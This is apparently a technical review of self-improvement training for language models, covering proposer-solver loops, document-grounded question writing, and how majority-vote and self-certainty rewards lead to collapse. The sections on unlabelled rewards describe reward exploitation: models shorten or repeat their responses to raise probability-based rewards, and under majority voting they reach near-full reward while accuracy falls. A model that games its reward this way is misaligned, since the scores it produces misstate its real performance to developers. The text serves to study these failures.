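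In SPICE, both the proposer and the solver improved during training. The success rate of a fixed early solver fell from 55% to 35% as it was given questions from later versions of the proposer. When the proposer was fixed instead, the success rate rose from 55% to 85% with later versions of the solver.

### The original ranking

SPICE's developers compared it with R-Zero, with Absolute Zero (which checks coding tasks by running them) and with a version in which a stronger model wrote the questions. The table gives the average score on eleven benchmarks, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning.

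| Version | Outside input | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | None | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| Stronger question-writer | Documents and a stronger model | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| SPICE | Documents | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

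The stronger question-writer also worked from 20,000 documents, so its row compares a strong question-writer that never learns with a weaker one that does, rather than a stronger model with documents. The weaker one won on all four models. Nobody ran a strong question-writer that also learned, so the experiment can't separate the value of strength from the value of adapting to the solver.

SPICE consistently came first, but the order of the other methods varied between models. The stronger question-writer came second on Qwen3-4B but last among the trained versions of both 8-billion-parameter models. R-Zero and Absolute Zero were never more than 1.4 points apart. The comparison may understate the value of running code, because Absolute Zero practises on programming and none of the eleven benchmarks tests programming.

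The training conditions also differed. SPICE and Absolute Zero trained for 640 steps, but SPICE's solver made eight attempts at each question and Absolute Zero's made one. R-Zero got worse after five rounds, so the developers reported its best result. The methods used three different training algorithms.

In 19 of 44 cases, SPICE's score on a benchmark equals the best score among the other versions to the decimal. Such matches are unsurprising on AMC, where scores mostly move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would on a test of 40 questions. They are less expected on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, yet OctoThinker-8B scored 37.4 there with both R-Zero and SPICE. The matches are a good reason to give weight to reruns by other teams, though they don't show that any figure is wrong.

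### What the documents contributed

Running SPICE on Qwen3-4B with and without documents provides the most direct evidence of their effect. The average score was 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without, a difference of 3.2 points. The score with documents is one point below the 44.9 in the main comparison, so differences of about a point between versions deserve little weight.

The subject of the documents strongly affected what the model learned. The averages below are calculated from the individual benchmark scores because some published averages don't match them.

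| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3 | 27.9 | 35.8 |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Mathematics only | 53.6 | 29.8 | 45.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

Mathematical documents added 13 points in mathematics but only 2 in general reasoning, while general documents added 4 in mathematics and 9 in general reasoning. SPICE concludes that the mixture works best overall and reports an average of 43.2 for the mathematics-only version. But that version's eleven scores average 45.0, about the same as the mixture. The mixture is weaker in mathematics and stronger in general reasoning. Because seven of the eleven tests are mathematical, the average can't show whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

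In the comparison of question formats, one published average also doesn't match the scores. The version with only free-form questions has a published average of 43.7, but its scores average 45.1, slightly higher than the average for the version that mixes free-form and multiple-choice questions.

SPICE also compares four rewards for the proposer, keeping the documents in each case. The average score was 44.9 with SPICE's own reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's, and 41.4 with a simple threshold, which gives 1 for any question that some but not all attempts get right. It was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, which is higher the more often the solver fails. All eleven scores with Absolute Zero's reward are identical to those of the separate Absolute Zero system in the main comparison, so it is unclear whether they are additional evidence. If the other figures are right, the choice of reward can matter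 about as much as access to documents.

### Adding a small set of human questions

R-Few starts from R-Zero and adds examples from WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. One version uses a random 1% of the set, or about 2,300 examples, and the other uses 5%, or about 11,600.

The proposer gets up to five of the human examples each time it writes a question, and sometimes gets none so that it can still explore. The solver trains on both the examples and the proposer's questions. A filter keeps only questions of medium difficulty from either source, and the reward gives extra weight to the human ones.

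*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* compares R-Few with the earlier systems and with General-Reasoner, a model trained on the full set. The averages cover nine benchmarks.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
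| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

These averages are higher than those in the SPICE paper because they leave out the two AIME competitions, on which all the models do badly. Leaving them out raises SPICE's average on Qwen3-4B from 44.9 to 51.4.

For the smaller model, the full set of questions was clearly the most useful input, and documents helped slightly more than 11,600 questions did. For the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the data scored higher overall than General-Reasoner, which had 20 times as much. That lead depends on one test, AMC, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner scored 64.8. Without AMC, General-Reasoner leads by 0.1 points.

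R-Few reran R-Zero but copied the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero. This affects the comparison because R-Few's run of R-Zero averages 48.2 on Qwen3-4B, while SPICE's run averages 46.6 on the same nine tests. That 1.6-point difference between two runs of one method is about as large as the gain from adding 2,300 human examples.

More importantly, no version was trained on the 1% or 5% without self-play. Wang and colleagues found that a single question with its answer could produce most of the gain from a set of 1,209, so 11,600 examples might achieve a good deal by themselves. The table shows that R-Few improves on R-Zero, but not how much self-play adds to the human examples.

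When the researchers stopped training the proposer, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 in mathematics and from 38.9 to 37.4 in general reasoning. (The paper's text gives smaller drops, of 1.9 and 1.0.) R-Zero scored 67.6 and 36.3. This suggests that the human examples added little in mathematics unless the proposer was also learning.

R-Few's examples kept the proposer's questions from deteriorating. In R-Zero, a measure of varied wording fell from 35 to below 20 during the first 50 steps. It then rose, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. R-Few's questions stayed about the same length and kept their variety. Examples from one subject also tended to help most in that subject, much as SPICE's documents did.

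The label "human data" is also too simple for WebInstruct. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) note in *DARC* that pipelines of this kind often use stronger models, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, to ensure quality. General-Reasoner's advantage on the smaller model may therefore come partly from a stronger model.

### Reruns of SPICE

In *WIST*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero with its official code and rebuilt SPICE from its description, because its code wasn't public. They used the same four models and eleven benchmarks as the original comparison and added a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Fan and colleagues rebuilt SPICE with their own prompts and documents and tested it on R-Few's nine benchmarks, but copied the R-Zero scores instead of rerunning R-Zero. The table shows how many points SPICE was ahead of R-Zero in each comparison.

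| Model | Original | Li and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 1.1 | – |
| OctoThinker-3B | 4.9 | 2.7 | – |
| OctoThinker-8B | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

SPICE was ahead every time, which is decent evidence that documents help. But its advantage was usually much smaller than in the original comparison, and it nearly disappeared on Qwen3-8B.

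Neither rerun is an exact replication. Li and colleagues used only mathematical documents and trained SPICE for 50 steps instead of 640. R-Zero makes most of its gains early, so a short comparison probably favours it. The one lead that grew, on OctoThinker-8B, is also weaker as independent evidence, because three of the nine SPICE scores in that rerun match the original ones to the decimal.

WIST replaces the fixed collection of documents with the open web. A user names a subject, such as mathematics, and the model divides it into narrower and narrower topics, searches for pages on them, and then runs a loop much like SPICE's. It returns more often to topics that have produced questions of medium difficulty. WIST scored 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than SPICE on four of the five models. It scored 0.7 points lower on the smallest, which Li and colleagues think is more easily misled by noisy pages.

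Documents mattered more in medicine. Li and colleagues ran SPICE on a collection of medical papers and tested the trained models on three sets of medical questions.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.9 | 35.9 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2 | 45.1 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.1 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 59.1 |

On Qwen3-8B, SPICE led R-Zero by 8 points in medicine but only half a point on the main benchmarks. This fits the idea that documents mainly supply facts a model can't work out for itself. But the pattern isn't consistent, and the smallest model gained almost nothing from any method. The figures are also for each model's best checkpoint, chosen with hindsight.

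### Reading the text or answering questions about it

Fan and colleagues also included a comparison with ordinary training on documents, in which a model learns by predicting the next word. The original SPICE experiments lacked this comparison, which shows how much of the benefit requires a self-improvement loop.

DARC trains a proposer first and then a solver. The proposer learns to write questions of a requested difficulty about a document, and a fixed solver measures how hard they are. The proposer then stops training, and the solver trains on its questions in order of difficulty. A copy of the solver reads the document and answers each question several times, and a vote over those answers produces the answer key.

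| Training | 4B, mathematics | 4B, general | 8B, mathematics | 8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 27.9 | 63.3 | 33.1 |
| Predicting the documents' next words | 62.9 | 31.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| DARC | 66.7 | 34.1 | 71.1 | 37.8 |

On the 4-billion-parameter model, next-word prediction produced about 70% of DARC's gain in mathematics and more than half of its gain in general reasoning. It averaged 48.9 over all nine benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for R-Zero, so training on more text was as useful to this model as R-Zero's whole loop. On the 8-billion-parameter model, next-word prediction produced less than a third of the gain in mathematics and about half of the gain in general reasoning, so the questions mattered more there.

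The text seems to have helped more with writing questions than with answering them. When the researchers replaced the document-based answers with ordinary majority votes, the smaller model lost 1.7 points in mathematics and 0.5 in general reasoning. On questions where the smaller model's answers with and without the document differed in quality, the answer with the document was better only 50.9% of the time, and only 39.2% of the time when the document was long. A small model evidently struggles to find what it needs in a long text. Lu and colleagues' search agents depended much more on documents for checking answers, perhaps because their questions asked for facts that the solver couldn't work out.

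Fan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on Math12K, a set of mathematics questions with human-annotated answers. It scored 65.5 in mathematics and 33.2 in general reasoning, slightly below DARC's 66.7 and 34.1. Adding DARC's questions to the training data raised the scores to 66.7 and 34.4, almost the same as DARC alone. In this experiment, documents were a good substitute for a medium-sized set of mathematics problems, and using both was hardly better than using documents alone.

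General-Reasoner is harder for DARC to match. On Qwen3-4B it averages 54.3 against DARC's 52.2, and most of the difference is in general reasoning (37.6 against 34.1). On Qwen3-8B the two are about level, at 56.0 and 56.3. On the smaller model, none of the self-improvement loops in these comparisons matched training on a large, varied set of questions with answers.

### Stronger models as question-writers

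Using a stronger model also gave weak results in WIST, as it had for SPICE's question-writer. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-14B build WIST's map of mathematical topics, then used the map to train Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B did slightly worse than with a map it had built itself. Qwen3-14B tended to choose narrower and harder topics, which led to more questions that Qwen3-4B always got wrong.

Fan and colleagues replaced their trained proposer with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose instruction-tuned model. The solver's scores fell by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 in general reasoning.

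All three comparisons suggest that a question-writer should be good at judging what its student can almost do, and that general ability is a poor substitute for this skill. None of the comparisons included on-policy distillation, so they don't show that stronger models are poor teachers.

### Better algorithms with the same signal

Li, He and colleagues (2026) improved R-Zero in *R-Diverse* without adding documents or human questions. They found that R-Zero's repetition penalty compares questions only within one batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds. The penalty also compares only wording, so it treats a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as different from one about cars and wheels even if the same calculation solves both.

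R-Diverse stores earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare the underlying reasoning, one model translates each question into a short program, and another measures how similar the programs are. The solver also trains on some old questions so that it can still answer them.

After five rounds, Qwen3-4B averaged 52.59 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.07 with R-Zero. Qwen3-8B averaged 56.46, compared with 54.69. The two helper models are external, but they only measure similarity and don't identify which answers are right.

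These gains are larger than the lead that SPICE, which uses documents, had over R-Zero when the WIST team reran both on the same two models, although the benchmarks differ. R-Zero is therefore a weak baseline for what a model can do without documents or human questions. Some of the improvement credited to an outside signal in the tables might come from a better way of choosing questions.

### Changing only the source of the verdict

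In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) isolated the value of an answer key by comparing two versions of training on logic puzzles. The model had to work out which characters were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. Both versions used the same training method and supplied puzzles, and only the source of the verdicts on the model's answers differed.

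Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, started at 31.0% accuracy. One round of training on its own verdicts raised this to 40.7%, while one round with the answer key raised it to 46.6%, so self-judgement gave about 60% of the key's benefit. Two more rounds without the key brought accuracy to 44.1%, still below one round with it. The gap was much smaller for a 12-billion-parameter version that criticised and revised its answers over several turns, which reached 52.8% without the key and 53.6% with it. How much an answer key helps therefore depends on how well the model can already check its work.

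### How far small differences can be trusted

Many of the gaps between signals are only one or two points, and a single small test can produce a gap of that size. If a model answers 60% of 40 questions correctly, the standard error is about 8 points. An error that large on one benchmark can shift a nine-benchmark average by almost 0.9 points. Testing two models on the same questions reduces this error but doesn't remove it. On Qwen3-4B, WIST beat SPICE by 1.3 points over eleven benchmarks, and about two-thirds of that lead came from one of them, AMC.

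Starting scores are inconsistent in these comparisons, as they are in R-Zero's own results. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 51.6 on MMLU-Pro in SPICE's experiments and 37.4 in *R-Diverse*'s, so gains are not comparable between papers even when the model and benchmark have the same names.

Differences in the amount of computation could also change the ranking. Li and colleagues tried to match budgets where possible, but a SPICE run of 50 steps and an R-Zero run of three rounds involve different amounts of training. A method that improves slowly and steadily will lose a short comparison even if it might win a longer one. The only long runs here are the original ones, in which SPICE kept improving and R-Zero did not.

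All the models in the document comparisons have 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and most belong to the Qwen3 family. A larger model might need documents less because it has already learned more, or benefit from them more because it has better reading comprehension. The medical results show no steady trend with size, since SPICE's lead over R-Zero grew from 0.6 points at 4 billion parameters to 8.0 at 8 billion, then fell to 3.1 at 14 billion.

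Search agents are even harder to compare. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) explains that existing methods take their tasks from different sources, check them with different models and allow different numbers of searches. Many developers haven't released their trained models, so other researchers can't retest them under the same rules. The paper therefore compares its agent, ZEST-Search, with Dr. Zero's published results. ZEST-Search scored 38.2 and Dr. Zero 37.2, but one started from a pretrained model and could search three times, while the other started from an instruction-tuned model and could search five times.

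## Experiments that withhold outside answers or outside text

He et al. kept training conditions equal by withholding only the answer key, and they continued training long after the early gains. Besides the majority vote, they tested four rewards computed from the model's own token probabilities.

### Five rewards without an answer key

The main runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each reward.

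| Reward | What earns a high score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The answer that most attempts share | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from an even spread | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Responses became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Responses became repetitive |
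| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Responses became repetitive |

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. If each token has a probability of 90%, a response of ten tokens scores 0.35 and one of 50 tokens scores 0.005, so the model learns to leave out its reasoning. The two entropy rewards average over the tokens, which removes this penalty on length. But a model can raise the average by repeating a phrase, because each next word is then almost certain.

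Better reward formulas could probably fix some of these problems. He and colleagues expect that adjusting the probability reward for length would reduce its bias towards short responses. But accuracy also fell with the majority vote, which does not have this bias.

The researchers conclude that every method eventually fails, but their tests of self-certainty support this less clearly. Self-certainty stayed stable with every number of attempts they tried, though it improved the model very little.

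### How long the gains lasted

Training with majority voting was very sensitive to some settings. The model answered 64 questions at a time, and training was most stable when one update used all of them. Splitting the batch into 64 separate updates made training collapse within 20 steps, because most of the rewards came from an older version of the model. Runs with 32 attempts per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. A penalty for drifting from the starting model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

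The researchers then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. Collapse still occurred at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

*JURY-RL* (2026) points to one reason a majority becomes hard to reverse. When five of eight attempts agree, GRPO gives each of the other three an advantage of about −1.29. When seven agree, the one that differs gets −2.65, while each of the seven gets only +0.38. A rare correct answer therefore receives a larger penalty as the wrong majority grows. In the paper's analysis, this penalty grows without limit, but with eight attempts it can't exceed 2.65.

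### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

For a while, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on the answer key, even though many of the votes were wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain that this happens because each training step adds up the changes from every question in a batch and applies the total to the same weights. At the batch sizes they studied, a question's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels therefore do little damage unless many of them push the model in the same direction.

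They tested this by computing two updates from the same responses by Qwen3-4B-Base, one with majority votes and one with the answer key. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine between answer-key updates from different halves of the questions was 0.606, and it was 0.600 when one half's update used majority votes instead. Replacing the answer key with majority votes therefore changed the update hardly more than choosing different questions did. The first batch included 76 questions with a wrong majority answer, and the researchers estimate that the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

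Random errors mostly cancel out. If a fraction ε of the answer key's verdicts are flipped at random, the average update is:

(1 − 2ε) × the answer-key update

When 30% of the correctness labels are flipped at random, the update is 40% as large but points the same way. When the same share was flipped by one rule across all questions, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the update no longer pointed in that direction. Errors that recur across questions are therefore much worse than the same number of unrelated errors.

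This result applies to single updates. Over a full run, the model trained with the answer key still ended with more accurate majority answers to new questions. Small differences can accumulate, and each update also changes the model that generates the answers for the next vote.

### Training on one question at a time

He et al. looked for the same process in individual questions. They chose 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of the model on each for 100 passes, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. When the model always chose the most likely next token, its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already gave, whether or not that answer was correct.

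Training on a question that the model gets wrong can still help with other questions. In one experiment, the model trained on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong. Its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems it had learned to solve when trained on them directly, so it was probably already close to solving them. They are weak evidence that such training helps in general.

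### Small sets of questions

In the next experiment, the researchers varied the number of questions from 32 to 16,384 and kept training at 600 steps of 32 questions each. Runs with 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. When the researchers repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the 32-question runs never collapsed and the 512-question runs always did.

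Repetition can't explain this difference, because the model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's answers to those questions without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model had moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 questions as with 32, measured by KL divergence on the training questions. This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

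Training on a small set also raised scores when the majority votes were wrong. The researchers chose 32 questions on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the vote. After 100 steps, all the majority answers on these questions were still wrong, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen. "Stable" here means that the model did not get worse on other questions, even though it was still learning to give wrong answers to the ones it practised on.

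Training on a small set of questions can still be unsafe. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Its majority answers were almost all wrong throughout training. Its attempts agreed with each other more and more, and its accuracy fell to zero. Test-time training on a few questions is therefore a poor choice when the model can hardly solve any of them.

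### Why more questions can make collapse likelier

The theorem on majority-vote training treats each question separately, so it can't explain why training on 512 questions is more dangerous than training on 128. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation based on the weights that questions share. Some weights affect the answer to one question, while others change many answers together, for instance by making the model favour a particular number.

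Ding's simplest model has N questions with two possible answers each. The model answers each question three times and rewards the majority. If p is the probability of one answer, the average push towards it is:

push = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each question moves towards the answer it already favours. Apart from the step size, the change in a question's log-odds is:

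change = push ÷ N + λ² × average push over all questions

The first term comes from weights specific to the question, which receive only a 1/N share of the training. The second comes from a shared weight that every question affects. λ sets how strongly this weight affects the answers.

If each answer is the more likely one for half the questions, the average push is zero. But random sampling soon creates a small imbalance. While p lies between about 21% and 79% for most questions, moving all the answers in one direction increases the average push in that direction, so the imbalance grows. Once p is outside that range for most questions, the imbalance shrinks.

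The outcome depends on whether the questions settle on their own answers before the shared weight pulls them all to one side. More questions slow down the settling but not the pull. The critical number is roughly:

N ≈ 2.6 ÷ (λ² × ln(largest push ÷ starting push))

Ding estimated the constant 2.6 from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and questions that start at 62%, the starting push is 0.058 and the largest possible push is 0.096, so the formula gives about 510 questions, compared with 536 in simulation. Above the critical number, the model gave the same answer to every question, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while its reward rose almost to 1.

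Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one ordinary version, none of six runs collapsed with 16 training problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Another version took its output for the original digits and subtracted its output with the two halves swapped, which cancels any shift that affects all inputs equally. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared shift back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

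The intervention clearly works, but the design partly guarantees the result, because swapping the two halves always reverses this network's answer and so prevents it from giving the same answer to every input. The experiment shows that this kind of collapse requires a shared direction, but not that a language model would keep its accuracy without one.

In another test, Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across a batch. A large enough bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer every time. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network adopted a different rule that balanced the answers but was unrelated to the task.

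The theory also does not yet predict real training well. Ding's best method used measurements of the network before training to predict whether most runs would collapse. It was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The theory also implies that more attempts per question allow a larger set before collapse, whereas He and colleagues found that more attempts made collapse come sooner. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model.

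Wilson and colleagues agree with Ding that errors are dangerous when they point in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues found almost no common direction in the vote errors at the start of training. This is compatible with Ding's result, because in Ding's model even a tiny common direction could grow over many steps.

### Time to collapse as a forecast

A model whose confident answers are usually right should be able to train on majority-vote rewards for longer before those rewards become mostly wrong. He and colleagues count the steps until less than 1% of the rewards agree with those an answer key would have given. At that point, the model is earning rewards for almost every attempt even though nearly all its answers are wrong. They use the number of steps to predict which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key.

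With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer generally gained more from training with the answer key. The number of steps before collapse predicted these gains better than the usual method, which compares a model's success in one attempt with its success in 256. Testing all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

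He and colleagues say that the method needs no correct answers, but their definition of collapse uses them, because it compares each reward with the true one. A version without labels would have to detect collapse in another way, perhaps by checking whether almost all attempts agree. The method is inexpensive but not label-free, and the sample of seven models is small.

### Checking answers instead of counting votes

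The Countdown experiment replaced the vote with the model's own check of its arithmetic. This check, rather than the ground-truth function, appears to have supplied the reward, because He and colleagues compared the self-checking run with a separate run that used the ground-truth reward. If both runs had used the ground-truth reward, they would have been the same experiment.

Self-checking still relied on human help. The more reliable of the two prompts listed the checks to carry out, such as whether the expression used every number exactly once, and instructed the model not to look for its own solution.

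This loop trained on 4,000 puzzles, far more than the 512 that led to collapse under majority voting, and the model kept improving. One possible reason is that each Countdown puzzle supplies its own numbers. A model that reuses the same expression across puzzles will usually break the rules, and even a weak checker can detect this.

### Knights and Knaves

Qi and colleagues used logic puzzles, whose answers are harder to check than Countdown answers. They trained models on puzzles with two or three characters and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. The models wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. Qi and colleagues then formed pairs for preference training from the solutions with clear verdicts. In another version, the model first criticised and revised its wrong solutions.

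The table shows accuracy in per cent after one round.

| Model | Start | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

The gap between self-judgement and the answer key is smallest in the 12B result, at 0.8 points. But that comparison favours self-judgement, because only the self-judgement version used revision. When neither version used it, the gap was 2.5 points.

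A model's starting ability on these puzzles seems to matter more than its size. Qwen2.5-7B is larger than Gemma 3 4B but started with a lower score. Using its own verdicts, it achieved only 16% of the gain it got with the answer key, compared with 62% for the Gemma model.

The verdicts help explain why the smallest model gained so little. In a test with 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, the 1B model accepted 16 correct and 15 incorrect solutions, so its verdicts carried almost no information. The 4B model accepted 26 correct and 21 incorrect solutions. After one round of training, it accepted 31 correct and only 9 incorrect solutions, so it had also become better at judging solutions.

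Qi and colleagues also compare training on correct answers, which reached 53.3%, with training on the 4B model's own judgements, which reached 40.7% to 44.8%. The 53.3% result required a second stage of training, on puzzles with four or five characters, so their other two-stage runs allow a fairer comparison.

| First stage | Second stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdicts | Own verdicts | 44.8 |
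| Answer key | Own verdicts | 48.0 |
| Own verdicts | Answer key | 53.3 |
| Answer key | Answer key | 53.3 |

When the second stage used the answer key, using it in the first stage too made no difference. A developer with few labelled puzzles might do best to save them for the second stage. The second-stage puzzles were also harder, so the key might be more valuable on hard puzzles, not just late in training. But the model reached 53.2% when both stages used only easy puzzles, with its own verdicts first and the key second, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

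The scores for self-judgement are slightly inflated because Qi and colleagues tried several thresholds for accepting a verdict, and the table shows the best result for each combination.

### Ordinary reasoning benchmarks

The gains were much smaller when the models practised on 20,000 general reasoning questions.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
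| GSM8K | 89.2 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| Problems with tables | 84.5 | 87.4 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0 | 33.2 | 18.1 | 17.6 |

Increasing the Gemma model's training data to 40,000 examples brought little further benefit and lowered two of the scores. Many of the questions, such as requests for proofs, had no answer a program could check, so there was no answer-key version to compare with.

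Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't reliably judge such open-ended work. Another likely reason is that it had less room to improve. Before training, the 4B model solved 31.0% of the logic puzzles in one attempt and 78.0% in at least one of 32, a gap of 47 points. On MATH-500, the gap was only 18 points. Self-training barely changed the success rate over 32 attempts on either test, so nearly all the improvement came from more often solving problems the model could already solve in some attempts. Three rounds closed 28% of the gap on the puzzles but only 14% on MATH-500, so the smaller room for improvement explains only part of the weaker result.

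### Training on a model's own text

All these experiments supplied questions and gave the model some way to judge its answers. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) supplied neither in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. In each of three rounds, an OLMo-2 model wrote a billion tokens of text and then continued pretraining on it. In the simplest version, the model started each passage from an empty prompt.

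The table shows average scores on six benchmarks and perplexity on the original pretraining text. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better.

| Round | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
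| 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

Only the 13B model's first-round perplexity improved, and that improvement is doubtful because perplexity for the same model and setting rose from 10.50 to 10.60 in a separate table of control experiments.

Filtering the 7B model's text by perplexity at best preserved its starting score. Beginning each passage with 64 tokens of real text slightly slowed the 7B model's decline, leaving its score at 59.0 after three rounds, but did not change the 13B model's final score.

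As a control, the researchers trained the models on a billion tokens of human-curated text with the same settings. This raised the 7B model's score to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3, so the settings weren't causing the decline. A lack of variety didn't explain it either, since more varied text didn't consistently improve scores. GPT-4o preferred the original text to the 7B model's text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third.

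Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains in successful self-improvement probably come from pipelines in which people add outside intelligence. Their results support the weaker claim that unselected text didn't help the OLMo-2 models they tested. They didn't test a designed pipeline, and Alemohammad and colleagues found that a small Qwen2.5 model improved on its own unfiltered text. Pretraining may explain the difference, because the OLMo-2 models hadn't yet gone through its second stage, and ordinary web-style text didn't help the Qwen model either.

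### Model collapse and mixing in real text

Nakamura and colleagues' results resemble model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. When each model learns from text written by the previous one, its training data includes that model's sampling errors, and quality declines over the generations. Unlike training collapse, model collapse involves no reward that a model could exploit.

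A simple example shows how errors build up without real data. Suppose a program estimates the average height of a population from 100 real people. It then generates 100 artificial heights around that average, estimates the average again from them, and repeats this. If every generation uses only the newest sample, each adds the same amount of random error. By the tenth generation, the expected squared error is ten times what it was in the first.

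If the program keeps all the old data, including the real sample, each new sample has less influence. The total error relative to the first generation is then:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

If the real data is kept, the error stays limited however long the process continues, but the final estimate in this example is still worse than the original one. *Universality of the π²/6 pathway in avoiding model collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) examines how widely the limiting constant, π²/6, applies. Keeping the real data prevents the decline, but the generated data still adds no information, so any improvement has to come from selecting or checking what the model generates.

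The share of synthetic text in the training mixture also matters. Qi and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of synthetic text levelled off or reversed above a certain share. Nakamura and colleagues used no real text in their self-training rounds except the short openings of some passages.

### Why the results differ

The result depends most directly on the length of training. He and colleagues' majority-vote runs did not fall behind runs trained with the answer key until late in training. Qi and colleagues trained for at most three self-judged rounds, so the gap in the puzzle experiments is not a late collapse and might widen with more training.

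Larger models did better in Qi and colleagues' tests, but they collapsed sooner under majority voting. Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker model outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. The results are compatible, since a larger model may be a better judge over a few rounds and also learn to exploit a flawed reward faster. Earlier training also matters. Under majority voting, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

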